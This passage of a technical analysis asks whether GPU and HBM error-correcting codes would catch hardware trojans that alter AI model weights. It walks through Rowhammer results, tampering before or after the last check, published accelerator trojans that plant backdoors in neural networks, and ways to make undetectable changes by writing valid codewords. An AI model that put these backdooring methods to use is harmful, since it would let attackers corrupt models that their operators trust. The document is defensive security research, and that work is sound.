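| GPUThor | RTX A5000 | 377,552 | Not tested |

Even these flips were mostly isolated. On both cards, more than 99% were alone in their 16-byte piece of memory, where a single-error-correcting code would have repaired them. Multi-bit errors appeared at roughly the rate that chance would produce. On the A6000, a 128-megabyte bank had 14,311 flips on average. If these had landed at random among the bank's 8.4 million pieces, about 12 pieces would have received two flips, and the four tested banks averaged 13 such pieces. For the A5000, the same calculation gives 66, and the banks averaged about 77. The attack therefore caused errors the code could not correct mainly because it flipped so many bits.

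With ECC on, the A6000 detected 94 of the 95 errors it couldn't correct. These errors occurred about once an hour, and each made the card unusable until a reset. This is close to what defenders of error correction would predict, with two exceptions.

The card keeps running for up to 10 milliseconds after it detects an uncorrectable error, and programs can read the corrupted data during that time. Lin and colleagues used this delay to take control of the host computer. The delay matters less for a changed weight, because the program using the weight stops a moment later.

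The other exception was the silent error, in which three bits flipped in one codeword and the decoder treated them as a single flip, changed a fourth bit and continued. Lin and colleagues report that the card flags this as a corrected error, although The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* describes it as leaving no trace.

Their experiments also suggest that the card protects each 16 bytes of data with a separate check byte. This would weaken the case considerably. A decoder that repairs single flips in a word of 128 data bits and 8 check bits accepts 137 of the 256 possible syndromes. A randomly replaced half-block would therefore pass 54% of the time and a whole block 29% of the time, compared with 0.4% for a whole block if all 16 check bits protected it together.

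The real code probably differs in some detail, because 8 check bits are one too few to detect every double error in a word of that length. After some uncorrectable errors, the researchers found as many as 13 wrong bits in a 32-byte block, whereas two plain SEC-DED decoders would have added at most two wrong bits to the original flips. NVIDIA doesn't disclose the code. The researchers tested only the A6000 with ECC on, so the result doesn't show how NVIDIA's HBM cards divide their check bits.

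GPUThor's patterns flipped no bits on an A30, which has HBM2, or on several cards with GDDR6X or newer GDDR6. Earlier laboratory tests did flip bits in HBM2 after about 20,000 activations of a row, so HBM is not immune to Rowhammer. But the evidence on GPUs with error correction turned on comes from one model of workstation card.

NVIDIA changed its advice in August 2026. According to OSG, it told customers to combine system ECC with IOMMU isolation, which limits the parts of the host's memory that a GPU can reach. This isolation protects the host but not the weights in the GPU's own memory.

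### Why a trojan is a harder test than Rowhammer

An attacker using Rowhammer can't choose which memory cells are weak. Hu, Fei and colleagues, in *Quantifying Memory Cells Vulnerability for DRAM Security*, model how a cell's own leakage and the data stored around it affect how easily it flips. Attackers can arrange the surrounding data to make a flip more or less likely, but they still have to search for places where several weak cells fall within one codeword. Some of these attacks take days, and most of that time is spent on the search.

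A trojan's designer can choose which bits change and may know the code in advance, so every change can be one that the decoder misses. The designer could also have the trojan produce matching check bits, which removes the mismatch that the case depends on. A trojan also needs far fewer flips, because it could change only the bits that matter. GPUThor caused tens of thousands of flips per bank to get a handful of useful ones, and with ECC on, most of the flips would have added to the count of corrected errors.

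Unlike a Rowhammer attacker, a trojan designer must fix the circuit when the chip is made, possibly before anyone has trained the target model. The circuit must therefore find the right weights later or take instructions from outside. This makes a trojan harder to build, but it doesn't make the altered data easier for an ECC decoder to catch.

The Rowhammer results are therefore stronger evidence that a trojan could get past ECC than that ECC would stop one. If an outsider with poor control over the flips gets past a code, a trojan in the same memory could too, but a code's success against the outsider is little evidence that it would stop a trojan.

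### Codes that tolerate inexact weights

All the odds above are for a code that protects every bit of every weight. Several recent proposals for AI memory relax that protection because neural networks usually still work when their weights are slightly wrong.

RangeGuard, the range-checking code proposed by Ko and colleagues, never detects a change that keeps a number within its range, and a trojan's designer doesn't need to know the code to make such a change. One of the paper's examples uses a 4-bit label for a 32-bit value, so 16 labels cover about 4.3 billion bit patterns, or about 270 million patterns per label on average.

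The design suits accidental errors well. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format for weights, one bit holds the sign, eight hold the exponent and seven hold the fraction. Ko and colleagues show that flipping one fraction bit changes a number by at most half its size. Even flipping all seven changes it by less than its full size. Flipping one exponent bit can multiply the number by up to 2^128.

RangeGuard uses its check bits for these large errors. In tests with random flips, it kept language models accurate with one wrong bit in every million. Without protection, Llama-3.2-1B could lose much of its accuracy from one flip in a critical position.

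Deliberate changes differ from random errors because an attacker can coordinate them. Someone who controls only the fraction bits can change each weight by up to a factor of about two. Fine-tuning also alters a model's behavior through modest changes to many weights. A model's robustness to random errors of this size is therefore weak evidence that it would withstand deliberate ones.

The controller keeps a conventional code alongside RangeGuard, and the operating system selects one or the other for each region of memory. An operator worried about tampering could keep the weights under the conventional code, which is exact, and use RangeGuard for temporary results, but the weights would then lose RangeGuard's protection against large faults.

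*Breaking the HBM Bit Cost Barrier* (Xie, Ul Haq and colleagues, 2025) proposes removing on-die ECC so that memory makers can sell cheaper dies with more faulty cells. The controller would do all the error correction, using codewords of up to 2 kilobytes. To save circuitry, the design can also protect only the most important bits. For bfloat16, it always protects the exponent, and in the exponent-only version the sign and fraction, which make up half of each weight, bypass the code and have no check in memory.

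Their tests show why protecting only the exponent bits is tempting. When they flipped one bit in a thousand in the exponents alone, the worst-affected of three models fell to 38% of its normal score on MMLU, a broad knowledge test. Every model kept at least 94% of its score when the flips were confined to the fraction bits, and at least 84% when they were confined to the sign bits. The sign bits were therefore more sensitive than the fraction bits, and since ECC would check neither, it would miss a trojan that reversed the signs of selected weights.

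Losing the on-die check matters little against a trojan at point B, because the same company makes the cells and the decoder. How the controller uses its check bits matters more. REACH, a related design by Xie and colleagues, gives each 32-byte block four bytes of check bits, twice as many as HBM's controllers have now, and uses them to repair up to two damaged bytes. A second code covers many blocks but repairs only the ones that the first code rejects.

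The extra repairs make detection worse. Of the 4.3 billion possible syndromes, about 41 million correspond to damage in no more than two bytes, so a randomly replaced block passes about 1% of the time. A CRC with half as many check bits lets through 1 block in 65,536. REACH still catches large-scale tampering almost every time, since ten such blocks would all pass with a probability of about 1 in 10^20. But it protects much less than the CRC against a trojan that needs to change only one block.

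## Tampering after the last check

The odds in the previous section apply when an altered block reaches a decoder with the original block's check bits, as it does at points B and C. At point D the weights change after the decoder has checked them, and at point A they change before the encoder has computed any check bits, so ECC cannot detect tampering at either point.

### Why the syndrome stays at zero

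If a trojan at point D changes a weight, the syndrome is still zero, because the controller has already computed it from the correct bits and discarded the check bits. The error log is accurate, since the block had no error when the controller checked it.

After the last check, the size of a change makes no difference to whether it is detected. In the earlier example of a replaced 12-megabyte matrix, a CRC would miss about six of the 375,000 altered blocks. If the trojan replaced the same matrix after the check, all 375,000 would reach the arithmetic units, and the controller would report no errors.

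If a trojan alters the weights at point A, the encoder computes check bits that match the altered weights. For example, suppose the data in the (7,4) code from the first section are 1100, and a trojan changes the last bit, which belongs in position 7, before encoding. The encoder receives 1101 and computes the check bits for that.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | Syndrome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
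| Codeword for 1100 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Position 7 flipped in storage | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 7 |
| Same data bit changed before encoding | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

A bit flip in storage gives a syndrome of 7, and the decoder repairs it. The change before encoding gives a valid codeword that differs from the original in four positions, one changed by the trojan and three by the encoder.

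From then on, ECC protects the altered weight. If one of its cells leaks, the decoder restores the altered value, and memory scrubbing writes that value back.

A weight altered at point A stays altered in memory, so anyone who reads the memory back and compares it with the file will find the difference. At point D the memory stays correct and the change exists only inside the processor. A trojan there can act only on some inputs, or stay inactive during a test.

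Point A is more serious during training. The processor writes new weights to memory after each step, and developers regularly save them to files called checkpoints. A checkpoint would contain the altered weights, and a checksum computed from it would match them.

An accidental fault can produce both kinds of error in sequence. *Syndrome Decoding for Silent Data Corruption in Quantized Integer GPU Arithmetic* (2026) describes what happens when radiation flips a bit in the multiply-and-add circuits of an NVIDIA H100. Parity bits and ECC don't detect the fault because it occurs in logic, not storage. The GPU writes the wrong sum through its ECC-protected caches to HBM3 without reporting an error. The error arises after the last check on the inputs, as at point D, and the wrong sum then reaches the memory's encoder, as at point A.

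An HBM maker can't normally reach either point through its own stacks, unless the complete controller moves into the base die.

### The end-to-end argument

Computer networks had the same problem decades ago. At MIT, gateways connected several local networks, and each hop from one gateway to the next had its own packet checksum, so programmers assumed that the network delivered data reliably. But the checksum did not cover data stored inside a gateway. One gateway began swapping a pair of bytes about once in every million bytes it copied from one buffer to another. This damaged operating system source files that passed through the gateway, and their owners had to compare them by hand with old listings.

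The story comes from Saltzer, Reed and Clark's *End-to-End Arguments in System Design* (1984), which gives a general principle for such cases. They argue that some functions can be complete and correct only with the help of the application at the two ends of the communication system. Their main example is a program that copies a file from one computer to another. The disks, the buffers, the software and the network can each damage the file. Guarding every step separately would be difficult, and the programmer doesn't write all of the software involved.

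"End-to-End Arguments in System Design" proposes a checksum that travels with the file. After the transfer, the receiving program reads its copy back from disk, recomputes the checksum and sends the result to the first computer for comparison with the original. If the values differ, the transfer starts again. This check covers every step, including the copying inside a gateway.

With this check in place, a more reliable network only reduces the number of retries. Saltzer and colleagues therefore see low-level checks as a way to improve performance. They still consider these checks useful, since without them a long file might never arrive intact over a bad network.

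Memory ECC repairs or reports most accidental faults between the controller's encoder and its decoder, and without it large training runs would suffer many more corrupted values. But weights need protection all the way from the file the developer released to the circuits that multiply them, and ECC covers only part of that path. Its protection starts after the weights have passed from the file through the host computer to the accelerator, and it ends before they enter the caches.

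The link from the host, usually PCI Express, doesn't close the first gap either. PCI Express adds a checksum to each packet, but the receiving circuit removes it after checking it. Between that point and the memory controller's encoder, neither the checksum nor the error-correcting code covers the weights, just as no checksum covered the bytes inside the MIT gateway.

### Trojans that researchers have built in accelerators

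Several research groups have built or simulated trojans that act inside an accelerator or its memory controller. Two of these designs change weights, while the others change the data that the weights act on, or the results.

The trojan in *Evil from Within* is the clearest example at point D. The researchers ran a commercial Xilinx accelerator design on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits users can reconfigure after purchase. A loading unit streams the network's weights from memory outside the accelerator into a small on-chip buffer. The trojan is in this unit and replaces a few of the weights on their way into the buffer, before the accelerator uses them.

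The test network recognized traffic signs. With 30 altered weights, it classified a stop sign as "right of way" 78.15% of the time when the image contained a special pattern covering 6.25% of its area. Accuracy on ordinary images stayed at about 94%, the same as the original network's after quantization, which rounds weights to fewer bits. Changing more weights increased the attack's success rate only to about 83%.

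The trojan added 0.24% to the accelerator's circuitry and no clock cycles to its running time. It changed neither the model file nor the copy in external memory, so a cryptographic check on either would pass.

The paper gives the 30 weights as 0.069% of the model's parameters. That percentage seems to count only the last layer, which has about 44,000 weights connecting 1,024 neurons to 43 sign classes. The whole network has millions of weights, so the trojan changed a much smaller share of it.

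The researchers' trojan is also programmable, which deals with the difficulty from the previous section that a trojan's designer must finalize the circuit before anyone has trained the target model. An attacker leaves the trojan empty during manufacturing, obtains the model later, works out which weights to change and loads the new values into the chip. In the researchers' tests, such backdoors still worked 79% to 92% of the time, on average, after 20 rounds of further training had changed the model.

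But the attacker needs access twice, once to the chip's design or production and again to the device in use. The experiment also left out the hidden channel that the second step would need, because an FPGA's owner can load new values through the ordinary configuration file. The paper argues that the attack would also work on chips with fixed circuits, such as Google's TPU. On such a chip, the attacker would have to build the channel into the hardware.

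*Tiny Changes, Big Drops*, by Grimsholm, Westergren and colleagues, tests a slower kind of tampering, in which six different trojans alter the weights of LeNet-5, a small image classifier from the 1990s, on an FPGA. The researchers first ranked the weights by how strongly the network's error responds to each one. The trojans then changed the most sensitive weights over time, reducing accuracy by up to 83.6 percentage points, to as low as 15.2%. The largest trojan used 136 lookup tables, the FPGA's basic logic units, or about 0.30% of the total.

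A gradual decline is harder to recognize as an attack. According to IEEE's summary of the work, the accelerator appears to work normally because the loss of accuracy is small at any one time. LeNet-5 has only about 60,000 weights, though, so an accelerator may be able to keep all of them on the chip, in which case DRAM error correction would not be involved.

A trojan in the memory controller sits closest to the error-correcting codes. In *Practical Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Memory Trojaning*, Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) assumed that a supplier sells an infected memory controller to an accelerator's designer and that the rest of the system is trustworthy. Their trojan tampers with data other than the weights. One version overwrites some of the network's intermediate results with zeros as the controller writes them to memory. Another replaces part of an input image as the controller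 reads it.

Zeroing 30% of the values in the convolutional layers cut ResNet's accuracy by 95%. The image-altering version inserts a patch of 16 by 16 pixels and blanks out the area around it. The network then output the attacker's class more than 80% of the time on the four models used to design the patches, and more than 60% of the time on four others. The researchers tested these effects in software and designed the circuits only to estimate their size, which was 0.09% of the controller's area for the zeroing attack and 0.24% for the image attack. *Memory Trojan Attack on Neural Network Accelerators*, an earlier conference paper by Zhao, Hu and colleagues, described only the zeroing attack and put its size at 0.088%.

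ECC's effect is less clear here because the trojan is in the same block as the encoder and decoder, and neither paper describes their relative positions. The trojan zeroes data at the output of the queue that holds them on their way to memory. If a controller computes check bits before the data enter the queue, the trojan is in the covered stretch. The zeros will then leave with the check bits of the original data, and the next read will expose most of the changes. If the controller computes check bits after the queue, the trojan is at point A, and ECC won't detect the change because the check bits will match the zeros.

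A trojan in the controller could also alter weights, since every weight read from memory passes through it, but the attacker would need to know which weights to change. Hu and colleagues targeted images and intermediate results instead, so their attack works without knowledge of the model.

Some trojans change the network's answers without altering the stored data. *HAMLOCK* (Amgain, Lobo and colleagues, 2026) splits the attack between the model and the hardware. The attack alters up to three neurons to respond unusually strongly to a small pattern in the image. On an ordinary chip, the altered model still classified images containing the pattern correctly and chose the attacker's class at most 0.6% of the time. On an infected accelerator, the trojan detects the strong response and raises the score of the attacker's class. There, the attack succeeded 93% to 100% of the time.

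Amgain and colleagues report that the trojan adds at most 0.1% to the accelerator's area and that the altered model loses less than three percentage points of accuracy on ordinary images. They target custom chips for small devices and exclude GPUs.

The altered neurons in HAMLOCK are part of the model that the user loads. The memory would store their weights with valid check bits and return them unchanged, so ECC would work as intended and preserve the attacker's changes. A checksum might help, depending on who altered the model. If the attacker published the model, the checksum would match the altered version. If the customer trained the model and the chip's manufacturer altered it afterwards, comparing it with the customer's original would reveal the change.

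In *FINN-Tro*, Ahmed, Karki and Jungeblut (2026) altered the software that turns a trained network into an FPGA design so that it added a trojan to the last layer. They did not change the weights or the model file. In the worst case, accuracy on a set of handwritten digits fell from 92.96% to 10.12%, close to guessing among ten classes.

| Work | What the trojan changes | Reported size | Main test |
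|---|---|---|---|
| *Evil from Within* | Weights on their way into the on-chip buffer | 0.24% more circuitry | Commercial accelerator design on an FPGA |
| Grimsholm and colleagues | Weights | Up to 136 lookup tables, about 0.30% | LeNet-5 accelerator on an FPGA |
| Hu and colleagues | Intermediate results and input images in the memory controller | 0.09% to 0.24% of the controller | Software simulation, with circuits for the size estimate |
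| Amgain and colleagues | Output scores | Up to 0.1% of the accelerator | Image classifiers, with circuits for the size estimate |
| Ahmed and colleagues | Output scores | Up to 6.71% more lookup tables | Two small accelerators on an FPGA |

The sizes are not directly comparable because each percentage has a different base. Hu and colleagues' larger trojan takes up 0.24% of the controller but only 0.00065% of a chip the size of an early TPU. It would take up an even smaller share of a modern GPU, which is a larger chip.

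None of these five projects reports a test with ECC-protected memory, so the conclusion that ECC would miss the trojans is an inference from where they act. The inference is direct for the trojans in the loading unit and in the last layer, because the memory's decoder never receives the altered data. It is weaker for the controller trojan, where it depends on the order of the circuits, and for the LeNet-5 trojans, whose exact position relative to any memory code is unclear.

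The closest measurement comes from research on accidental faults. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) used a detailed circuit model of a data-center GPU with ECC on its caches and memory. The researchers fixed individual points in the processor's logic permanently at 0 or 1, ran small test programs, and examined the corrupted results. These faults are far cruder than a trojan, but they act in the same part of the chip, and the errors they caused reached the output despite the ECC.

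### Codes inside the processor

A trojan inside the processor still risks detection in some places, because the controller's decoder isn't the only one on the chip. Data-center GPUs also have parity or ECC in their caches and register files, and a designer can protect the on-chip network in a similar way. A trojan that flips bits in the L2 cache's storage cells would have to get past that cache's decoder, with odds similar to those at point B.

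Each error-correcting code protects data only within a particular structure. After the controller checks a block from HBM, the block crosses the chip to the L2 cache, where an encoder computes new check bits in a different format. The weights may have no check bits for part of this trip. If a trojan alters them there, the new check bits will match the altered weights, and every later read from the L2 cache will give a syndrome of zero.

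The MIT gateway had this flaw. The stretch between the two circuits is point D for the HBM code and point A for the cache's code. The same flaw can occur each time the weights move to another structure. The table applies when each structure has its own code, which varies between chips, and nothing else protects the data in between.

| Gap | Where the altered weight ends up | How long the change lasts |
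|---|---|---|
| Between the controller's decoder and the L2 encoder | In the shared L2 cache, for every core that reads it | Until the cache replaces the data |
| Between the L2 decoder and the L1 encoder | In one core's L1 cache | Until that cache replaces the data |
| Between the L1 decoder and the register file's encoder | In one core's registers | Until the program overwrites them |
| Between the register file's decoder and the multiplier | Only in the result | One operation |

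In every row, the copy in HBM stays correct, so scrubbing the HBM would find nothing wrong. A program that only reads weights doesn't write them back, so the altered copy disappears when the cache reuses the space.

The trojan in *Evil from Within* also acts in such a gap, between the external memory and the on-chip buffer. Adding ECC to the buffer wouldn't expose it if the encoder came after the loading unit, because the encoder would compute its check bits from the replaced weights.

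Chip designers have a practical reason to keep changing codes. HBM delivers 32 bytes with check bits that cover all 32 together, while a GPU register holds four bytes. A circuit can't check four bytes with a code computed over 32, so the four bytes need their own check bits.

### What unbroken protection would close

Designers can close a gap between two codes by overlapping them. The circuit between the codes computes the new check bits from the arriving data, then tests that same copy of the data against the old check bits. If the data changed before the new encoding, the old check fails, and if the data changes later, the next decoder finds a mismatch with the new check bits.

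A chip often sends a signal along two wires at once. If one branch leads to the old check and the other to the new encoder, a trojan on the second branch could alter the weights without disturbing the check on the first. To detect this, the chip can compute the new check bits from the checked branch and store the data from the other. Any difference between the branches then appears as an error at the next read, unless the new code can't detect it.

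Overlapping codes would catch many accidental errors in the circuits between the caches. They would also stop some insiders. For example, a company that supplies only the on-chip network could alter the data passing through its block but couldn't reach the encoders and decoders on either side. As with a memory maker at point C, its changes would have to satisfy a code it doesn't control.

The protection still ends at the register file, since ordinary multipliers take plain numbers without check bits. *SwapCodes* (Sullivan, Hari and colleagues at NVIDIA, 2018) extends it a little further. It builds on a known method in which a program runs each instruction twice and compares the results. In software, this needs extra comparison instructions and roughly twice as many registers. SwapCodes uses the register file's ECC to make the comparison. One run supplies the data and the other the check bits,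 so if a fault affects only one run, the next read of the register reveals a mismatch.

Running the computation twice and comparing the results catches accidental faults because they rarely affect both runs in the same way. A trojan that altered the weight before it reached the register would go undetected, since both runs would use the same wrong weight and give the same wrong result. A trojan in the multiplier could also corrupt both runs in the same way. Catching these changes requires a check on the results that doesn't depend on the same copy of the weights or the same circuits.

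No arrangement of codes stops an insider who can change the checking circuits. The company that designs the whole processor can do this, and so can the foundry, which has the layout of the entire chip. Either could change the weights and recompute the check bits, suppress the error signal, or place the trojan after the last decoder. A chip designer's employees often have access to only part of the design, so overlapping codes could still make the attack harder for one employee working alone.

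The end-to-end argument has the same limit. Saltzer and colleagues put the check at the ends of the system and assumed that the programs there would work correctly. Moors, in *A critical review of "End-to-end arguments in system design"*, makes trust an explicit criterion for deciding whether a function belongs at the ends or somewhere in between. For weights, one end is the arithmetic circuit, and the firms that make it could have planted the trojan. An operator who doesn't trust those firms would have to run the check on other hardware. *Evil from Within* suggests one such check, comparing many of the accelerator's outputs with those of the original model running in software.

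## A trojan that writes valid codes

The odds given earlier for points B and C assume that the trojan leaves the check bits alone. But the memory stores those bits beside the weights and sends both across the interposer together, so a trojan at either point can reach both. If it changes the check bits to match the altered weights, the result is a valid codeword, and the decoder accepts it every time.

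### Changes that give a syndrome of zero

All the codes described so far for HBM are linear, which means that the sum of two codewords is another codeword. Flips therefore go undetected when their pattern is itself a codeword, as in the first section's example. Karpovsky points out in *Robust Codes (Weak Attacks)* that an attacker can make an undetectable error by using any codeword as the error.

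A code with k data bits has 2^k codewords, one for each possible data string. One of them is all zeros and changes nothing, which leaves 2^k − 1 changes that the decoder never detects. The (7,4) code has 15. Four patterns, one for each data bit, generate all of them:

| Data bit to flip | Check bits to flip with it | Whole pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Position 3 | Positions 1 and 2 | 1110000 |
| Position 5 | Positions 1 and 4 | 1001100 |
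| Position 6 | Positions 2 and 4 | 0101010 |
| Position 7 | Positions 1, 2 and 4 | 1101001 |

To flip several data bits, we add their rows, and any check bit that appears twice cancels.

If the memory holds 0111100, the codeword for 1100, adding the last pattern gives 1010101, the codeword for 1101. If it holds 0110011, the codeword for 1011, the same four flips give 1011010, the codeword for 1010. The pattern works on any stored word, so the trojan's designer can calculate it in advance, and the trojan doesn't have to read the weights.

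The decoder also mishandles most other patterns. Of the 127 possible changes to a seven-bit word, 15 give a syndrome of zero, and the decoder repairs only the 7 single flips and miscorrects the other 105. Hamming's eighth bit turns many of those miscorrections into reported errors, but it leaves 15 undetectable changes, each of which now flips at least four bits.

Extra check bits therefore help catch random errors but not deliberately chosen ones. In HBM, the controller's code covers 256 data bits, so 2^256 − 1 changes pass, one for every possible alteration of the sixteen weights. There are 2^272 possible patterns of change across the data and check bits together, so a random one passes a CRC only once in 65,536 tries. The on-die code doesn't reduce the number of changes that pass, because each altered 272-bit block has its own matching set of 32 on-die check bits. The earlier guarantee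 that a CRC catches any change to a single 16-bit weight also fails here, because it holds only while the check bits stay as the controller wrote them.

The attack doesn't depend on a weakness in a particular code. An encoder applies a fixed rule to the data, so anyone who knows the rule can compute the same check bits. This is not a problem when the code only has to catch accidental faults, such as a leaking memory cell. Stopping an attacker requires a rule that includes something the attacker doesn't have, such as the secret key in a message authentication code (MAC).

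### Whether the designer knows the code

The most obvious obstacle is secrecy. A memory maker knows its own on-die code but must also match the controller's, which vendors rarely publish.

DRAM makers treat their on-die codes as trade secrets. Patel, Kim and colleagues (2020) report in *Bit-Exact ECC Recovery (BEER)* that the makers would not disclose them even under confidentiality agreements. The team still recovered the codes for 80 LPDDR4 chips from three major manufacturers, using only software.

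They stop refreshing the memory so that cells lose their charge, and choose the stored data so that only certain cells can fail. They then record where the decoder miscorrects, which depends on the exact matrix H. A solver searches for the one matrix that would produce all the observed miscorrections. For codes with 128 data bits, the search took a median of 57 hours.

Patel and colleagues had no official codes to compare their results with, and they did not publish the codes they recovered. In simulation, their method identified all 115,300 codes they tried. Chips of the same model seemed to share one code, so a single analysis would cover every chip of that model.

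BEER applies only to codes inside the memory. I think a memory maker who wants the controller's code has an easier problem in principle, because an HBM stack receives the controller's check bits with every write, whereas BEER has to work without check bits. A linear code is fully determined by how each data bit affects the check bits, so enough pairs of data and check bits would reveal the code. Researchers have already worked out controller codes by experiment. Cojocar and colleagues did this for AMD and Intel memory controllers before their Rowhammer attack got past the error correction in DDR3 servers.

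Timing may protect the operator more than secrecy does, because the maker has to finalize a memory die before it can study that die beside a new accelerator. This obstacle disappears if the accelerator's designer keeps the same code from one generation to the next, or if the trojan can take new instructions after manufacture, as the one in *Evil from Within* can.

### Scrambled and encrypted weights

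Many controllers scramble data by adding a pseudo-random string of bits, p, before storing them and subtracting it when reading them back. They do this for electrical reasons, to avoid long runs of identical bits, but it also stops a trojan in the memory from recognizing particular weights.

Masking the weights with a one-time pad doesn't stop the trojan from changing them. Cramer, Dodis and colleagues (2008), in *Detection of Algebraic Manipulation with Applications to Robust Secret Sharing*, point out that a one-time pad hides a message perfectly but still lets an attacker add a string to it undetected. If the memory holds w + p and the trojan adds e, the controller removes the pad p and gets w + e. The syndrome is still He, so an error pattern that passed the check without the pad still passes.

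The attacker loses some control, because setting a weight to a chosen value requires knowing the old one. The attacker can still flip a weight's sign without knowing its value, and in the tests described earlier, models tolerated flipped signs worse than flipped fraction bits. The attacker must also know where the weight is, and when the contents are scrambled, can tell this only from the address.

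Encryption with a block cipher is a stronger obstacle. Flipping one bit of ciphertext turns a whole block, typically sixteen bytes, into noise after decryption. If the controller computes its check bits before encrypting, the noise fails the check almost every time. If it computes them afterwards, bit flips that produce a valid code still pass, and the accelerator receives eight random 16-bit weights. Those weights can ruin a model's accuracy, but they are poorly suited to installing a backdoor.

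### Time and circuit area

Recomputing check bits takes circuitry and adds delay, and either might reveal the trojan. The best figures on this come from defensive work. In *Packet Security with Path Sensitization for NoCs*, Boraten and Kodi synthesized several encoders for a 40-nanometer process. An encoder for a SEC-DED code over 204 data bits took 0.33 nanoseconds, and one for a 32-bit CRC took 1.09 nanoseconds.

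Added delay is the weakest of the obstacles. A read from HBM takes hundreds of clock cycles, so an extra nanosecond is small. The memory maker also specifies the stack's read delay and could include a little slack. Delay is a somewhat larger obstacle in a DRAM die, where logic is slower than in a processor, though less so in an HBM4 base die. A trojan that adds a fixed pattern to a block doesn't need an encoder, because its designer has done the encoding in advance.

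### A trojan inside the DRAM chip

In *TrappeD*, Nagarajan, De and colleagues (2020) designed and simulated a trojan at point B. They assume a dishonest chip factory adds circuits to unused areas of a memory chip. The trojan stays dormant until a program accesses one chosen address many times. The trigger occupies about 43 square micrometers, roughly 0.00005% of a typical memory chip, which they consider too small to find by optical inspection.

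It has two kinds of effect, both produced in the circuits around the cells. The first makes cells lose their charge sooner, so that stored 1s decay to 0s before the next refresh. In a simulation of 1,000 cell variations, 4.8% failed under a mild version and 43.6% under a stronger one. Cells holding 0 were unaffected.

ECC would almost always detect this. An HBM block occupies 304 bits in the die. If half are 1s and 4.8% of those decay, about seven of its bits flip, scattered over several symbols. The on-die decoder would report nearly every such block as uncorrectable. Nagarajan and colleagues conclude more generally that with a CRC or an error-correcting code in place, the attacker can only deny service, unless the trojan also alters the check bits to match.

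The second effect copies one row of cells into another while the chip restores the first row's charge. The researchers demonstrated it in an emulator of a small open-source processor, where a program read a secret number that the trojan had copied to an address the program controlled. The emulator only imitated the copying in logic, so the demonstration shows the consequence for software but does not test how real DRAM behaves.

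They present the copy as a way to leak data, but it seems to me a bigger threat to error correction than the decaying cells. Their array keeps the check bits in extra columns of the same rows. If an HBM die also keeps all 304 bits of each block in one row, a copied row would include valid check bits for both codes, and every block in it would pass even though the weights belong to a different part of the model. The trojan would need no information about either code. A controller that mixed the address into its check bits would detect the copy, because the copied check bits would have been computed for a different address.

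Such a swap replaces thousands of bits with others the attacker did not choose, so it is better suited to damaging a model than to steering it.

Nagarajan and colleagues suggest two countermeasures. One is to reserve a few dummy bits in each row, write known values to them and check them while the machine runs. Decaying cells would change the dummy bits. A copied row would change them only if the values differed from row to row, and a trojan that altered selected blocks would not change them. The other countermeasure is to move the check bits out of the suspect chip.

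### Check bits in a separate, trusted chip

Nabeel, Ashraf and colleagues (2020), in *2.5D Root of Trust*, develop that second idea for systems assembled from untrusted chips. They put the connections between the chips, and the circuits that monitor and control them, into an interposer from a trusted factory. The interposer could optionally compute check bits for every write and store them in a separate trusted memory. On each read, it would check the data against those bits and reject any that failed. Their prototype has 64 small Arm cores, and they describe the memory check as something they envision.

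Separation prevents the trojan from writing matching check bits, so it can make only those changes to the data that leave the check bits as they were. In the (7,4) code, this cuts the possible patterns from 15 to one, the flip of positions 3, 5 and 6 together. The improvement is this large because the toy code has almost as many check bits as data bits.

HBM has one check bit for every 16 data bits. Of the 2^256 − 1 undetectable changes, at least 2^240 − 1 alter only data. All of these flip several bits across more than one weight, so an attacker who wants to change one weight must also change others, which may be tolerable in a large model. Nabeel and colleagues' example, a Hamming code with four check bits for each byte, would miss 15 of the 255 possible changes to a byte and add 50% to the memory. Mirroring the data in trusted memory would catch every change but add 100%.

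Size is another difficulty. Nagarajan and colleagues argue that a check-bit memory is small enough to test rigorously for trojans. But for an accelerator with 288 GB of HBM4, a check-bit memory one sixteenth that size would be 18 GB, which is still large and would have to be made by someone. The controller would also have to read from it on every access to the weights.

### Codes that are not linear

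Another line of research changes the code. *Error control scheme for malicious and natural faults in cryptographic modules* (Gay, Karp and colleagues, 2020) explains that engineers usually judge a code by its minimum distance, because small errors are the most likely. Against an adversary, the worst case matters. For any change e, the error-masking probability Q(e) is the share of codewords that e turns into another codeword. The code's detection kernel is the set of changes with Q(e) = 1, which go undetected whichever codeword is stored. In a linear code, the kernel is the entire code. In a robust code, the kernel contains only the all-zero string, so every nonzero change can be detected for at least one codeword.

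A robust code has to be nonlinear. Karpovsky gives a small example with two data bits and one check bit. Ordinary parity sets the check bit to the sum of the data bits, while the robust version uses their product, which is 1 only when both bits are 1. The table applies the change 011 to both codes.

| Data | Parity codeword | After the change | Robust codeword | After the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
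| 00 | 000 | 011, valid | 000 | 011, detected |
| 01 | 011 | 000, valid | 010 | 001, detected |
| 10 | 101 | 110, valid | 100 | 111, valid |
| 11 | 110 | 101, valid | 111 | 100, valid |

The change always passes the parity check and passes the robust one half of the time. Which half depends on the stored data.

Larger codes bring the fraction down. A block of HBM can be read as sixteen 16-bit numbers, x₁ to x₁₆, and a quadratic code sets the check bits to

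w = x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ + … + x₁₅x₁₆,

with the arithmetic done in a finite field so that every result also has 16 bits. Suppose the trojan changes x₁ by e₁ and x₂ by e₂. The first product then shifts by e₁x₂ + e₂x₁ + e₁e₂. For the change to pass, that shift, plus any from the other products, must equal the change to the check bits. If e₁ isn't zero, then for any values of the other numbers exactly one value of x₂ satisfies the condition, out of 65,536. So no change to the data passes more than 1 time in 65,536, and a change to the check bits alone never passes. The code needs no more space than the two bytes that HBM's controller has now.

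The robust code's protection assumes that all data are equally likely and that the attacker picks the change without knowing them. Karpovsky's title calls these weak attacks. Weights fit these assumptions poorly. Many models are public, so the attacker can look up the block and calculate a change that passes. Even if the model is private, a trojan on the read path has access to the block and could recompute w with the same circuit that the controller uses. The robust code does rule out the simplest attack, a fixed pattern that works on any data.

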